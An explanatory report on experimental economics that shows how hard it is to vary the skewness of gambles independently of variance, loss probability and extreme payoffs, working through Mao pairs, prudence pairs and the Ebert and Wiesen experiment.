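# Isolating skewness from variance, loss probability and extreme payoffs when designing gambles

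## What skewness measures and why it is hard to vary alone

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. A gamble (economists also say "lottery") is a list of payoffs, each with a stated probability. Its skewness is positive when the long tail of payoffs is on the winning side, as with a lottery ticket, and negative when it is on the losing side, as with an uninsured house that might burn down. Economists have proposed a taste for positive skewness to explain why the same people buy both lottery tickets and insurance, and neuroscientists have looked for brain activity that tracks skewness. Both groups need gambles that differ in skewness and in nothing else that could explain the choices or brain activity they observe, and such gambles are hard to construct.

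Baumann (2023), in *How Useful is Statistical Skewness of Financial Data in Decision Making?*, describes two gambles that both have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 100. The first is a $10 lottery ticket with a small chance of paying $2,005, so its buyer loses 10 with probability 0.99751 and gains 1,995 with probability 0.0024938. The second carries a rare large loss, gaining 10 with probability 0.978 and losing 671.67 with probability 0.022. Someone who looked only at the mean and standard deviation would have no reason to prefer either, yet it is easier to imagine many people buying the ticket than taking the rare-loss gamble. The ticket has a skewness of +19.95, and the rare-loss gamble has a skewness of −6.52.

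The two gambles differ in skewness, but they also differ in other ways. The ticket loses nearly every time, but never more than 10. The rare-loss gamble loses only about once in 45 plays, but it can lose as much as 671.67. A person who cared only about avoiding large losses would pick the ticket, and so would a person who liked skewness.

### The formulas, and one gamble worked through

Write xᵢ for the payoffs of a gamble and pᵢ for their probabilities. Then:

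- Mean: μ = Σ pᵢxᵢ
- Variance: σ² = Σ pᵢ(xᵢ − μ)², whose square root σ is the standard deviation
- Third central moment: μ₃ = Σ pᵢ(xᵢ − μ)³
- Skewness: μ₃ / σ³
- Kurtosis: Σ pᵢ(xᵢ − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

A gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise has a mean of 2, so its payoffs lie 8 above the mean and 2 below it. The variance is 0.2 × 64 + 0.8 × 4 = 16, and the standard deviation is 4. The third central moment is 0.2 × 512 − 0.8 × 8 = 96, which gives a skewness of 96/4³ = 1.5. The fourth central moment is 0.2 × 4,096 + 0.8 × 16 = 832, which gives a kurtosis of 832/4⁴ = 3.25.

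Cubing keeps the sign of each distance from the mean and gives longer distances disproportionately more weight. In the example, the win is four times as far from the mean as the zero payoff and a quarter as likely, so their probability-weighted distances cancel. But they contribute 102.4 and −6.4 to the third central moment. The imbalance is more extreme for Baumann's ticket, where the jackpot contributes about 19.95 million and the ordinary loss about −125. Practically all of the ticket's skewness comes from a payoff that occurs once in 400 plays. Skewness this large is far outside the usual range. Von Hippel (2010) notes in *Skewness* that it rarely exceeds 2 or 3 in either direction in most practical settings.

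The third central moment grows with the stakes, but skewness does not. Doubling both payoffs of the worked gamble multiplies the third central moment by eight, from 96 to 768, and leaves skewness at 1.5. Restating the gamble in cents multiplies the third central moment by a million. Ebert and Wiesen (2009) give the two quantities separate symbols in *An experimental methodology testing for prudence and third-order preferences*, but Chiu (2010) points out in *Skewness Preference, Risk Taking and Expected Utility Maximisation* that the literature has often confused them. The confusion is harmless when two gambles have equal variance, because both quantities rank them the same way. It matters a good deal when the variances differ, because the third central moment equals skewness times σ³, so a response to the size of the stakes can look like a response to skewness.

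Kurtosis belongs on the list because skewness sets a lower bound on it. Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, argues that the only unambiguous meaning of kurtosis is how extreme the tails are, and that the common reading of it as "peakedness" is a mistake. If s is the skewness, kurtosis is always at least s² + 1. *Lottery Spending* uses this inequality when discussing the very high kurtosis of survey data on gambling expenditure. To prove it, let z = (x − μ)/σ. The average of (z² − sz − 1)² cannot be negative, and it expands to kurtosis − s² − 1. The two sides are equal exactly when the gamble has two outcomes, which is why the worked example has a kurtosis of 1.5² + 1 = 3.25.

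By the same rule, Baumann's ticket has a kurtosis of 399 and the rare-loss gamble has a kurtosis of about 43, so comparing them does not hold kurtosis constant. The ticket's true mirror image, with every payoff reflected about the mean of −5, would almost always pay 0 and would lose 2,005 with probability 0.0024938. It has the same mean, variance and kurtosis as the ticket, but a skewness of −19.95. Experimental economists use this kind of reflection to build matched pairs.

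### Skewness and the gap between mean and median

Many people instead think of a skewed distribution as one whose mean lies further towards the long tail than its median. The median is the middle payoff, with at least half the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. This idea can be turned into a measure by dividing the mean minus the median by the standard deviation, which always gives a value between −1 and +1. The value is (−5 + 10)/100 = 0.05 for the lottery ticket and −0.15 for the rare-loss gamble, so it has the same sign as skewness for both gambles.

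A gamble with negative skewness can have a mean above its median, and one with positive skewness can have a mean below it. Baumann constructs a gamble that loses 10,000 with a probability of one in a billion, wins 300.01 with a probability of about one in 100,000, and otherwise loses a fraction of a cent. Its standard deviation is 1 and its skewness is about −730, because the rare loss contributes −1,000 to the third central moment and the less rare win only 270. Yet its mean is slightly above its median. Less contrived cases are common. A gamble that makes ten independent draws, each with a 9% chance of paying 1, has a mean of 0.9 and a median of 1, and von Hippel calculates a skewness of +0.906. Von Hippel (2005) explains that payoffs that come in steps easily break the rule because the median itself can have a large probability, leaving unequal probabilities above and below it. In the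 ten-draw gamble, about 39% of the probability is below the median and 23% is above. The greater probability below brings the mean under the median, but the skewness is positive because it cubes deviations from the mean, which gives the largest payoffs more weight.

Measures of skewness agree more closely for gambles with only two outcomes. *Salience and Skewness Preferences* (Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster, 2020) relies on a proof by the economist Sebastian Ebert that the conventional notions of skewness coincide for these gambles. The mean–median measure always has the same sign as skewness here, but it can rank gambles in the opposite order. It is 0.5 for the worked gamble and 0.05 for the lottery ticket, even though the ticket's skewness is thirteen times as large. Measures based on quartiles fare worse. The lottery ticket's quartiles and median are all −10, so the jackpot doesn't affect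 them.

A skewness of zero does not guarantee symmetry either. A gamble that loses 4 with probability 1/3, wins 1 with probability 1/2 and wins 5 with probability 1/6 is asymmetric, but its mean and third central moment are both zero. An experimenter who uses zero skewness as a neutral baseline also has to check the payoffs.

Some statisticians prefer to compare whole distributions instead of single numbers. In van Zwet's ordering, which Chiu describes, distribution A is more skewed than distribution B if the function that maps each payoff in B to the payoff at the same percentile in A curves upward throughout. This condition is strict, so many pairs cannot be ranked. Most experiments use the standardised third moment, which is what "skewness" means in the rest of this report.

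### Loss probability and extreme payoffs

Loss probability is the total probability of payoffs below the reference point, which separates losses from gains. Baumann sets the reference point at zero, which gives the lottery ticket a loss probability of 99.75%. If the same ticket were free, every payoff would be 10 higher. The gamble would pay either 0 or 2,005, and its loss probability would be zero. Its variance, skewness and kurtosis would stay the same, because all three depend only on distances from the mean.

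Loss probability can also jump when the payoffs barely change. *Do people care about loss probabilities?* (Zeisberger, 2022) describes two gambles that are identical except for one tiny payoff, which is just above zero in one and just below it in the other. In the worked example, replacing the payoff of 0 with a loss of one cent raises the loss probability from zero to 80%. The mean and variance hardly change, and skewness stays at exactly 1.5 because the skewness of a two-outcome gamble depends only on the probabilities.

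When the alternative to a gamble is a sure amount of money, a person may take that amount as the reference point and count anything less as a loss. Symmonds, Wright and colleagues (2011) offered participants this kind of choice in *Deconstructing risk*, and one of their models of the choices set the reference point at a sure £1.20 instead of zero.

A gamble's extreme payoffs are the largest and smallest it can give, however unlikely. One of Baumann's gambles has a worst payoff of −100 with a probability of one in a trillion, which most people would treat as impossible. Two gambles can therefore have the same worst payoff without being alike in any way a person would notice.

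Changing skewness usually changes these properties, and often the variance too. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster illustrate the problem with a stylised horse-race bet that pays 1/p with probability p and nothing otherwise. The mean is always 1, but variance and skewness both rise as p falls. At p = 0.5 the variance is 1 and the skewness is 0, at p = 0.1 they are 9 and 2.67, and at p = 0.01 they are 99 and 9.85. (They write that skewness rises with p, which is a slip.) A preference for long shots among bets of this form could therefore reflect a taste for either skewness or variance.

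Holding the variance fixed removes that ambiguity but leaves others. All three gambles below have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4.

| Payoffs (probabilities) | Skewness | Kurtosis | Worst payoff | Best payoff | Chance of less than 0 | Chance of less than a sure 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 (20%), 4 (80%) | −1.5 | 3.25 | −6 | 4 | 20% | 20% |
| −2 (50%), 6 (50%) | 0 | 1 | −2 | 6 | 50% | 50% |
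| 0 (80%), 10 (20%) | +1.5 | 3.25 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 80% |

Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster derive that, for any two-outcome gamble with a fixed mean and variance, raising the skewness raises both payoffs and the probability of getting the lower one. This happens because the gamble is defined by only three numbers, two payoffs and one probability, and its mean, variance and skewness together determine all three.

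Adding outcomes makes it easier to vary skewness separately from other features, and Baumann uses four-outcome gambles to show that loss probability need not rise or fall with skewness. However many outcomes a gamble has, though, its skewness remains partly tied to its extreme payoffs. If the best payoff is M above the mean, each payoff's cubed deviation from the mean is at most M times its squared deviation, so the third central moment is at most Mσ² and skewness is at most M/σ. A skewness of 3 therefore requires a payoff at least three standard deviations above the mean. The lottery ticket nearly reaches this limit, with a jackpot 20 standard deviations above the mean and a skewness of 19.95.

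### What a preference claim and a coding claim assert

Bougherara, Friesen and Nauges (2021), in *Risk Taking with Left- and Right-Skewed Lotteries*, define skewness seeking as preferring the gamble with the larger skewness when mean, variance and kurtosis are equal. They distinguish it from prudence, a stricter property that requires the preference to hold whichever gamble has the higher kurtosis. Both definitions describe choices, and neither requires people to calculate a third moment. Expected utility theory assumes that a person ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their payoffs. Chiu notes that a general preference for larger third moments is consistent with this theory only if utility is a cubic function of money. With any other utility function, features of the gamble beyond the first three moments generally affect its value.

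To claim that a brain or network has a skewness code is to claim that some measured activity in it varies with the skewness of the gambles on offer, and that no other property of those gambles explains the variation. This differs from claiming a preference for skewness, because a region might track skewness in a person whose choices ignore it, and a person might reliably choose positively skewed gambles without any part of the brain representing skewness as a quantity.

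The table shows that other rules could easily produce the same choices as either one. Someone who dreads the worst payoff, is drawn to the best, or minimises the chance of ending below zero will choose the gamble with skewness +1.5 over the one with −1.5. If the person minimising the chance of a loss instead treats a sure 2 as the reference point, the choice reverses, and the same aversion to losing looks like a dislike of skewness. Brain activity that followed any of these quantities would correlate with skewness across the three gambles. Burke and Tobler (2011), in *Reward skewness coding in the insula independent of probability and loss*, used only gains and kept the probabilities constant to exclude two of the alternative explanations, loss and probability.

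Probability weighting, the tendency to treat small probabilities as larger than they are, is a rival explanation that is harder to rule out. Suppose a person treats the 20% chances in the table as 25%. The gamble with skewness +1.5 then seems worth 2.5 on average and the one with −1.5 seems worth 1.5, although both have a true mean of 2. This person would correctly count as skewness seeking under Bougherara and colleagues' definition, which concerns only which gamble people pick, but the choice would not be evidence that skewness itself affected the decision. Symmonds and colleagues tried to limit this distortion by using no probabilities below 0.1, and they compared a model with probability weighting against one with a separate term for skewness. Matching the mean, variance and kurtosis of two gambles cannot rule out probability weighting, because the distortion changes the probabilities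 from which all the moments are computed.

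## Two-outcome gambles with equal mean and variance and opposite skewness

Reflecting a two-outcome gamble about its mean produces another with the same mean and variance but with the probabilities swapped. Ebert and Wiesen call the two a Mao pair, after J. C. T. Mao, who presented gambles of this kind to company managers in a 1970 survey on capital budgeting (how companies choose which investments to fund). Ebert and Wiesen's experiment included the following pair, with payoffs in an experimental currency worth €0.15 a unit.

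| | Negatively skewed gamble | Positively skewed gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs (probabilities) | 0 (75%), −80 (25%) | −40 (75%), 40 (25%) |
| Mean | −20 | −20 |
| Variance | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Skewness | −1.15 | +1.15 |
| Kurtosis | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Chance of less than 0 | 25% | 75% |
| Best payoff | 0 | 40 |
| Worst payoff | −80 | −40 |

The negatively skewed gamble pays 20 above its mean with probability 0.75 and 60 below it with probability 0.25. Its variance is 0.75 × 400 + 0.25 × 3,600 = 1,200, and its third central moment is 0.75 × 8,000 − 0.25 × 216,000 = −48,000. The positively skewed gamble reverses the signs of these deviations, so it has the same variance and a third central moment of +48,000.

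Ebert and Wiesen prove that this pattern continues through all the higher moments, with even moments equal and odd moments opposite in sign. Kurtosis therefore matches automatically, because it is based on the fourth moment. The fifth moment changes sign along with the third, so a choice between the two gambles cannot show which of these moments mattered. The differences in the last three rows of the table are a bigger concern, because anyone would notice them.

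### Building a pair to order

For any mean E, any positive variance V and any skewness S, Ebert and Wiesen prove that exactly one two-outcome gamble has those three values. Let p be the probability of the higher payoff. The recipe is:

1. p = 1/2 − S / (2√(4 + S²))
2. Higher payoff = E + √(V(1 − p)/p)
3. Lower payoff = E − √(Vp/(1 − p))

With E = −20, V = 1,200 and S = 2/√3 (1.15 when rounded), step 1 gives p = 0.25. The higher payoff is −20 + √3,600 = 40, and the lower payoff is −20 − √400 = −40. Reversing the sign of S gives the other gamble in the pair, with p = 0.75 and payoffs of 0 and −80.

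To see why only one gamble fits, let d be the distance between the two payoffs. The higher payoff lies (1 − p)d above the mean and the lower one lies pd below it. Working out the moments gives a variance of p(1 − p)d² and a third central moment of p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)d³. When the third central moment is divided by the cube of the standard deviation, d cancels:

Skewness = (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p))

As p rises from 0 to 1, this expression falls steadily from very large positive values to very large negative ones and takes each value once, so the chosen skewness determines p. Given p, the variance determines d, and the mean then determines the two payoffs, leaving the experimenter nothing else to adjust.

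The recipe often produces awkward amounts. In another of Ebert and Wiesen's pairs, one gamble yields −3.48 with probability 72% or −61.64 with 28%, and the other yields −36.52 with 72% or 21.64 with 28%. An experimenter who wants round numbers can choose p before the skewness. At p = 0.1, the higher payoff is exactly three standard deviations above the mean and the lower one is a third of a standard deviation below it. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster use a pair of this type with a mean of €108 and a standard deviation of €36. The positively skewed gamble pays €216 with probability 10% and €96 otherwise, and the negatively skewed one pays €120 with probability 90% and nothing otherwise.

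Papers define p differently. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster use it for the probability of the lower payoff rather than the higher one, so their formula for p has a plus sign where step 1 has a minus sign. Combining one paper's formula for p with the other's payoff formulas produces a gamble skewed in the wrong direction.

### Why loss probability and the extreme payoffs change too

The skewness of a two-outcome gamble depends only on p, the probability of the higher payoff. If the lower payoff is a loss and the higher one is a gain, the loss probability is 1 − p, so loss probability alone determines skewness. This holds for any stakes, mean or variance, as long as one payoff stays on each side of the reference point. The link matters because people care about the chance of losing. Among the measures of downside risk that Unser (1998) compared in *Lower Partial Moments as Measures of Perceived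 Risk*, loss probability best explained how risky investors thought a stock was.

Under the recipe, the best and worst payoffs of the positively skewed gamble each exceed those of its partner by the standard deviation times the size of the skewness. In Ebert and Wiesen's pair, this difference is 34.64 × 1.1547 = 40, so the best payoff is 40 instead of 0 and the worst is −40 instead of −80. In Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster's pair, the difference is €96.

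An experimenter can equalise loss probability by setting all payoffs in both gambles on the same side of the reference point. In Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster's pair, neither gamble can lose money. But if the experimenter also offers a sure €108 and participants take that as the reference point, the loss probability is 10% for the negatively skewed gamble and 90% for the positively skewed one. This problem arises whenever the sure alternative equals the gamble's mean, because the mean of a two-outcome gamble always lies between its payoffs.

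Which gamble in a pair is more likely to lose can depend on the reference point. Measured against zero, the positively skewed gamble is more likely to lose in the pair tabulated above, but less likely to lose in the other seven of Ebert and Wiesen's eight Mao pairs. In one of those seven, the negatively skewed gamble pays −3.48 or −61.64 and so always loses, while the positively skewed gamble loses 72% of the time. Measured against the mean, the positively skewed gamble is more likely to fall short in all eight pairs. Participants also received 80 or 160 units to cover losses, and someone who counted that money as part of the payoff would see no losses. A researcher who does not know which reference point participants used cannot tell whether avoiding losses would lead them towards or away from the positively skewed gambles.

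The experimenter also has to decide whether one random draw determines the outcome of both gambles. In the instructions for the tabulated pair, Ebert and Wiesen described a box of 100 numbered balls. Balls 1 to 75 paid 0 in the negatively skewed gamble and −40 in the positively skewed one, and balls 76 to 100 paid −80 and 40, respectively. A participant comparing the gambles ball by ball would see that the positively skewed gamble was worse by 40 on 75 balls and better by 120 on 25.

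A different assignment of balls could make one gamble worse than the other by 40 on 50 balls and better by 40 on the other 50, without changing either gamble's payoffs or probabilities. The difference between the gambles would then have no skewness. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster call the skewness of this difference "relative skewness" and found experimentally that it affects choices. A study that compares several Mao pairs therefore needs to link the two gambles' draws by the same rule in every pair.

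### The cost for a whole set of gambles

Researchers often present many gambles and use regression to estimate the separate effects of skewness and loss probability. This works badly with two-outcome gambles that have one payoff on each side of zero. The gambles below all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100.

| Loss probability | Lower payoff | Higher payoff | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
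| 0.1 | −300.0 | 33.3 | −2.67 |
| 0.2 | −200.0 | 50.0 | −1.50 |
| 0.3 | −152.8 | 65.5 | −0.87 |
| 0.4 | −122.5 | 81.6 | −0.41 |
| 0.5 | −100.0 | 100.0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −81.6 | 122.5 | +0.41 |
| 0.7 | −65.5 | 152.8 | +0.87 |
| 0.8 | −50.0 | 200.0 | +1.50 |
| 0.9 | −33.3 | 300.0 | +2.67 |

Across these nine gambles, skewness has a correlation of about 0.986 with loss probability and 0.95 with both the higher and the lower payoff. Its correlation with kurtosis is zero because the set includes each gamble's mirror image.

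Correlation between predictors multiplies the sampling variance of an estimated effect by the variance inflation factor. For two predictors with correlation r, this factor is 1/(1 − r²), which is about 36 here. The standard errors are therefore about six times as large as they would be with uncorrelated predictors. If 100 choices would have given adequate precision without the correlation, the experimenter needs roughly 3,600 for the same precision.

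This figure depends heavily on the range of probabilities. Dropping the gambles with loss probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 raises the correlation to 0.997 and the variance inflation factor to about 198. Adding gambles with loss probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 to the original nine lowers the correlation to 0.86 and the variance inflation factor to 3.9. But each added gamble has a payoff almost ten standard deviations from the mean and a kurtosis of 98, and most of the apparent separation between skewness and loss probability comes from these two gambles.

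The improvement also depends on assuming that the effect of loss probability is linear. Across any set of these gambles, skewness rises with loss probability, with a rank correlation of exactly 1, but it rises slowly near one half and quickly near 0 or 1. A regression with a linear loss-probability effect can identify an effect of skewness only from this curvature. If people's response to loss probability is also curved, the skewness estimate can reflect that response instead. A model with a separate effect for every loss probability cannot estimate an effect of skewness, however many choices the data contain, because no variation in skewness remains.

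### The same problem in poker data

*Skewness Preferences* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Kasinger and Schneider, 2022) studies 4,450,585 choices made during online poker games. In each case, betting had ended, two players remained, and only the undealt cards would decide the pot. The website showed both players their chances and offered each a sure payment equal to 99% of their expected winnings. In one example, a player with a 20% chance of winning $2.79 could take $0.55 instead. The opponent, with an 80% chance, could take $2.21.

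The two players face the same payoffs with swapped probabilities. Their gambles have equal variance and, in the example, skewness of +1.5 and −1.5. Their means differ, at about $0.56 and $2.23, so the gambles do not form a Mao pair. Players took the sure payment in 20.0% of cases when their gamble was negatively skewed and in 14.2% when it was positively skewed. In a regression that controlled for the mean and variance, raising skewness by one standard deviation reduced the share taking the sure payment, which averaged 17.1%, by 2.3 percentage points.

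Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues interpret this as a preference for skewness. However, they calculated skewness from the probability of winning alone, and their main regressions have no separate term for that probability in the hand being played. If players were more willing to take the sure payment when they were likely to win, for any reason, that behaviour could appear in the regressions as an effect of skewness. The large sample makes the estimates precise but does not remove this ambiguity. Half of the gambles had a skewness between −0.86 and +0.86, or winning probabilities between about 30% and 70%. In that range, skewness is nearly a linear function of the probability of winning.

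An underdog with a 20% chance of winning has an 80% chance of ending up with less than the sure payment, yet underdogs insured less often than favourites. This rules out a wish to avoid a likely shortfall as the explanation, because it would produce the opposite pattern. Probability weighting remains a good explanation, but players may also have compared the amounts at stake. In the example, the underdog gives up $0.55 for a chance to gain another $2.24, whereas the favourite risks $2.21 to gain another $0.58.

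### What Mao pairs are still good for

A Mao pair is a sound test of whether people care about anything beyond mean and variance. A theory in which only those two quantities matter predicts indifference, so a consistent preference for either gamble counts against it. Kurtosis cannot explain the preference either. When the reference point lies between the two payoffs of each gamble, which gamble someone picks can narrow the explanations further. Someone who picks the positively skewed gamble has accepted a higher chance of losing, so loss probability did not decide the choice, but the gamble's higher best and worst payoffs may have. If they pick the negatively skewed gamble instead, they may simply be avoiding the likelier loss. The direction of a change in brain activity does not narrow the explanations in the same way, because a signal that tracks loss probability could either rise or fall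 with it.

The recipe is also useful in theoretical work. Ebert (2015), in *On skewed risks in economic models and experiments*, describes two-outcome gambles by their first three moments so that economists can change skewness in a model while keeping the mean and variance fixed. He uses this to show that negatively skewed background risks (risks that people bear alongside the decision they are making) give people a very strong motive to save more because the future is uncertain (precautionary saving). The accompanying changes in loss probability and extreme payoffs do not invalidate such a result, because the model specifies how people value every payoff and probability. The economist does not have to infer from choices which feature people responded to.

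Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster apply the same method to salience theory, in which people give extra weight to payoffs that stand out from the alternative. They prove that for each combination of mean and variance there is one level of skewness above which a person following the theory chooses the gamble over a sure payment of its mean. For gambles with no negative payoffs, that level is above zero.

Ebert also recommends the three-moment description for calibrating gambles in experiments. A two-outcome gamble can have any combination of mean, variance and skewness, so an experimenter can match one to a more complicated gamble on all three and test whether people value them equally. Ebert and Wiesen similarly matched each of their eight Mao pairs to a pair of compound gambles, in which one random draw can lead to another. All four gambles had the same mean and variance, and the difference in skewness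 was the same within both pairs. If only the first three moments matter, people should favour the more positively skewed gamble equally in both pairs, even though the compound gambles can also differ in kurtosis.

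## Compound gambles that test prudence

The compound gambles that Ebert and Wiesen matched to their Mao pairs come from Louis Eeckhoudt and Harris Schlesinger's *Putting Risk in Its Proper Place* (2006), which defines prudence as a preference between two gambles. Suppose a person will lose a fixed amount if a coin lands tails, and must add a second risk, which leaves the average payoff unchanged, to either heads or tails. A prudent person adds it to heads, so that the risk and the loss never occur together. Under expected utility theory, prudence also drives precautionary saving, so economists have reasons besides skewness to measure it.

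### Building a prudence pair

Let k be the fixed loss and let ε be the added risk, which has a mean of zero and doesn't depend on the coin.

1. Flip a fair coin between a good state that pays 0 and a bad state that pays −k.
2. For the imprudent gamble, attach ε to the bad state. The gamble pays 0 with probability 1/2 and −k + ε with probability 1/2.
3. For the prudent gamble, attach ε to the good state. The gamble pays −k with probability 1/2 and ε with probability 1/2.

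A person is prudent only if they prefer the prudent gamble for every k, ε and level of wealth. No finite set of choices can establish that, so experimenters vary k and ε and look for a consistent pattern.

Write E[·] for a probability-weighted average. Both gambles have a mean of −k/2 and a variance of σ² = k²/4 + E[ε²]/2. The third central moment is E[ε³]/2 − 3kE[ε²]/4 for the imprudent gamble and E[ε³]/2 + 3kE[ε²]/4 for the prudent one. Ebert and Wiesen give the resulting differences, prudent minus imprudent:

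- Difference in skewness = 3kE[ε²] / (2σ³)
- Difference in kurtosis = 2kE[ε³] / σ⁴

The prudent gamble always has the greater skewness. It has lower kurtosis than the other gamble if the added risk, ε, is negatively skewed, with a rare large loss, and higher kurtosis if ε is positively skewed, with a rare large gain. If ε is symmetric, such as winning or losing the same amount on a second coin flip, the two gambles have equal kurtosis and are mirror images. The pair then has the same pattern of moments as a Mao pair.

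### Why prudence is more than a liking for skewness

In expected utility theory, let u be a person's utility function, and let c(w) = u(w) − E[u(w + ε)] be the expected utility they lose by bearing the risk ε when they would otherwise have w. The expected utility of the prudent gamble exceeds that of the imprudent one by ½[c(−k) − c(0)], so the person chooses prudently when the risk reduces expected utility more in the bad state than in the good one. This holds for every k, ε and level of wealth only if marginal utility falls at a slowing rate as payoffs rise, meaning that the third derivative of u is positive.

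Menezes, Geiss and Tressler had arrived at the same condition in *Increasing Downside Risk* (1980). They studied people who dislike having risk moved from high payoffs to low ones when the mean and variance stay the same. Ebert and Wiesen note that, under expected utility, this attitude is equivalent to prudence.

A positive third derivative of utility does not guarantee a preference for the more skewed of two gambles with equal mean and variance. For example, a person with the utility function u(x) = −e^(−x), whose third derivative is positive everywhere, might choose between a coin flip that wins or loses 1 and a gamble that loses 4 with probability 1/36, wins 5 with probability 1/45 and otherwise pays nothing. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but the coin flip has a skewness of 0 and the other gamble has a skewness of +1. Expected utility is −1.54 for the coin flip and −2.47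 for the skewed gamble, so this prudent person prefers the coin flip. The skewed gamble has a kurtosis of 21, compared with 1 for the coin flip, and its rare loss of 4 lowers its expected utility more than all its other outcomes combined.

For this reason, Ebert and Wiesen cite Brockett and Kahane's *Risk, Return, Skewness and Preference* (1992) against earlier experiments that treated a choice of the more skewed gamble as evidence of prudence. That interpretation assumes that moments beyond the third don't matter. Bougherara, Friesen and Nauges repeat the definition of prudence as skewness seeking at any level of kurtosis in *Risk-taking and skewness-seeking behavior in a demographically diverse population* (2022). This definition holds within prudence pairs, but the example shows that it doesn't extend to every pair with equal mean and variance.

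A person can also like skewness without being prudent. Someone who likes skewness but strongly dislikes kurtosis would make the prudent choice whenever the added risk is symmetric, but might refuse the prudent gamble when its kurtosis is much higher.

### Two pairs reduced to simple gambles

Multiplying out the probabilities turns each compound gamble into a list of payoffs, which makes the other differences visible. Ebert and Wiesen's pair ES1 has a fixed loss of 40 and an added risk with a 90% chance of winning 13.33 and a 10% chance of losing 120. Pair ES2 reverses the signs of the added risk, giving a 90% chance of losing 13.33 and a 10% chance of winning 120. All four gambles have a mean of −20 and a variance of 1,200.

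| | ES1 imprudent | ES1 prudent | ES2 imprudent | ES2 prudent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff at 50% | 0 | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| Payoff at 45% | −26.67 | 13.33 | −53.33 | −13.33 |
| Payoff at 5% | −160 | −120 | 80 | 120 |
| Skewness | −3.21 | −0.90 | +0.90 | +3.21 |
| Kurtosis | 13.40 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 13.40 |
| Chance of less than 0 | 50% | 55% | 45% | 95% |
| Best payoff | 0 | 13.33 | 80 | 120 |
| Worst payoff | −160 | −120 | −53.33 | −40 |

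Skewness differs by 2.31 within each pair, as it does in the matching Mao pair, whose gambles have loss probabilities of 25% and 75%. In ES1, the loss probabilities differ by only 5 percentage points, but both gambles are negatively skewed. Choosing the prudent one shows that a person prefers a mild left tail to a severe one, which is not the same as a taste for long shots. The prudent gamble's worst payoff is also 40 higher, so a person who only wanted to avoid the largest loss would also choose it.

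ES2 restores the full gap in loss probability. The prudent gamble loses money 95% of the time, and its main attraction is a 5% chance of 120 instead of 80. Its worst payoff is better by only 13.33. The shape of the added risk thus determines which rival explanation is most serious. A rare large loss creates a large difference between the worst payoffs, while a rare large gain creates a large difference between the best payoffs and, in this case, between the chances of losing.

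Some of these differences are unavoidable. Whatever the added risk ε, the prudent gamble has a higher best payoff and a higher worst payoff. The best payoff is higher by the smaller of k and the largest gain in ε, and the worst payoff is higher by the smaller of k and the largest loss in ε. If a loss is any payoff below zero, the prudent gamble is also more likely to lose. The difference is half the sum of the probability that ε is negative and the probability that ε is at least k, which is 5 percentage points in ES1 (half of 10%) and 50 in ES2 (half of 90% + 10%).

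However, the gap in loss probability depends on the reference point. Adding 40 to every payoff in ES1 makes the coin flip pay either 0 or 40. Each gamble then has a 5% chance of a loss, while the difference in skewness is still 2.31. Equal loss probabilities are impossible in a Mao pair with payoffs on both sides of zero, but the third outcome allows them here. The extremes still differ, at −120 and 40 for the imprudent gamble and −80 and 53.33 for the prudent one.

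### The Ebert and Wiesen experiment

Ebert and Wiesen had 72 students at the University of Bonn choose between the gambles in each of 16 prudence pairs and 8 Mao pairs. The students also made ten choices that measured risk aversion, and one of the 34 decisions, drawn at random, determined each student's payment. The screens showed the prudence pairs as ballot boxes. The first box held two balls marked "Up" and "Down", and the second held ten white and yellow balls that represented the added risk.

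The 16 prudence pairs came from a factorial design, which used every combination of four factors with two settings each. The fixed amount was a loss or a gain of 40, the student's endowment was 160 or 80, the student chose where to put either the fixed amount or the risk, and the risk had a longer tail of losses or of gains.

Students chose the prudent gamble in 65.1% of the prudence pairs and the positively skewed gamble in 77.1% of the Mao pairs. The two tendencies were only weakly correlated across students (rank correlation 0.28). These figures are from the 2009 working paper. The journal version, *Testing for Prudence and Skewness Seeking* (2011), keeps the main conclusions that prudence appears both in the aggregate and in individuals, and is not simply skewness seeking.

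Ebert and Wiesen classified students as prudent if they made at least 12 of 16 prudent choices, and as skewness seeking if they chose the positively skewed gamble in at least 7 of 8 Mao pairs. By these criteria, 34 students were prudent and 43 were skewness seeking, with 23 in both groups. Thus 68% of the prudent students were skewness seeking, but only 53% of the skewness seekers were prudent. Ebert and Wiesen conclude that most prudent people seek skewness but that skewness seekers may not be prudent.

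The evidence for that asymmetry is weak. Both percentages describe the same 23 students, and they differ only because one group is larger than the other. If the two classifications had been unrelated, about 20 students would still have met both criteria. The display may also explain part of the gap between 65% and 77%. Students saw each Mao gamble as a single graph of payoffs and probabilities, while the prudence pairs required them to combine two draws, and any confusion would push their choices towards 50%.

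Comparing prudence pairs that match on their first three moments is a stricter test of whether those moments govern choice. The four pairs below share a variance of 1,200, a skewness difference of 2.31, an endowment of 160 and the same question wording. The mean is −20 for ES1 and ES2 and 20 for ES9 and ES10.

| Pair | Fixed amount | Added risk | Loss probability, imprudent | Loss probability, prudent | Chose prudent gamble |
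|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES1 | Loss of 40 | Rare large loss | 50% | 55% | 68.1% |
| ES2 | Loss of 40 | Rare large gain | 45% | 95% | 59.7% |
| ES9 | Gain of 40 | Rare large loss | 5% | 5% | 50.0% |
| ES10 | Gain of 40 | Rare large gain | 45% | 0% | 75.0% |

A person who responded only to mean, variance and skewness would make the same choice in ES1 as in ES2, and in ES9 as in ES10. But the share choosing prudently differs by 25 percentage points between ES9 and ES10. Loss probability is consistent with that difference, because choosing the prudent gamble removes a 45% chance of losing in ES10 but doesn't change the chance of losing in ES9. It fits the experiment as a whole less well. The prudent gamble was more likely than the alternative to end below zero in all eight pairs with a fixed loss and in none of the eight with a fixed gain, yet students chose prudently slightly more often with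 the fixed loss (66.3% against 63.9%).

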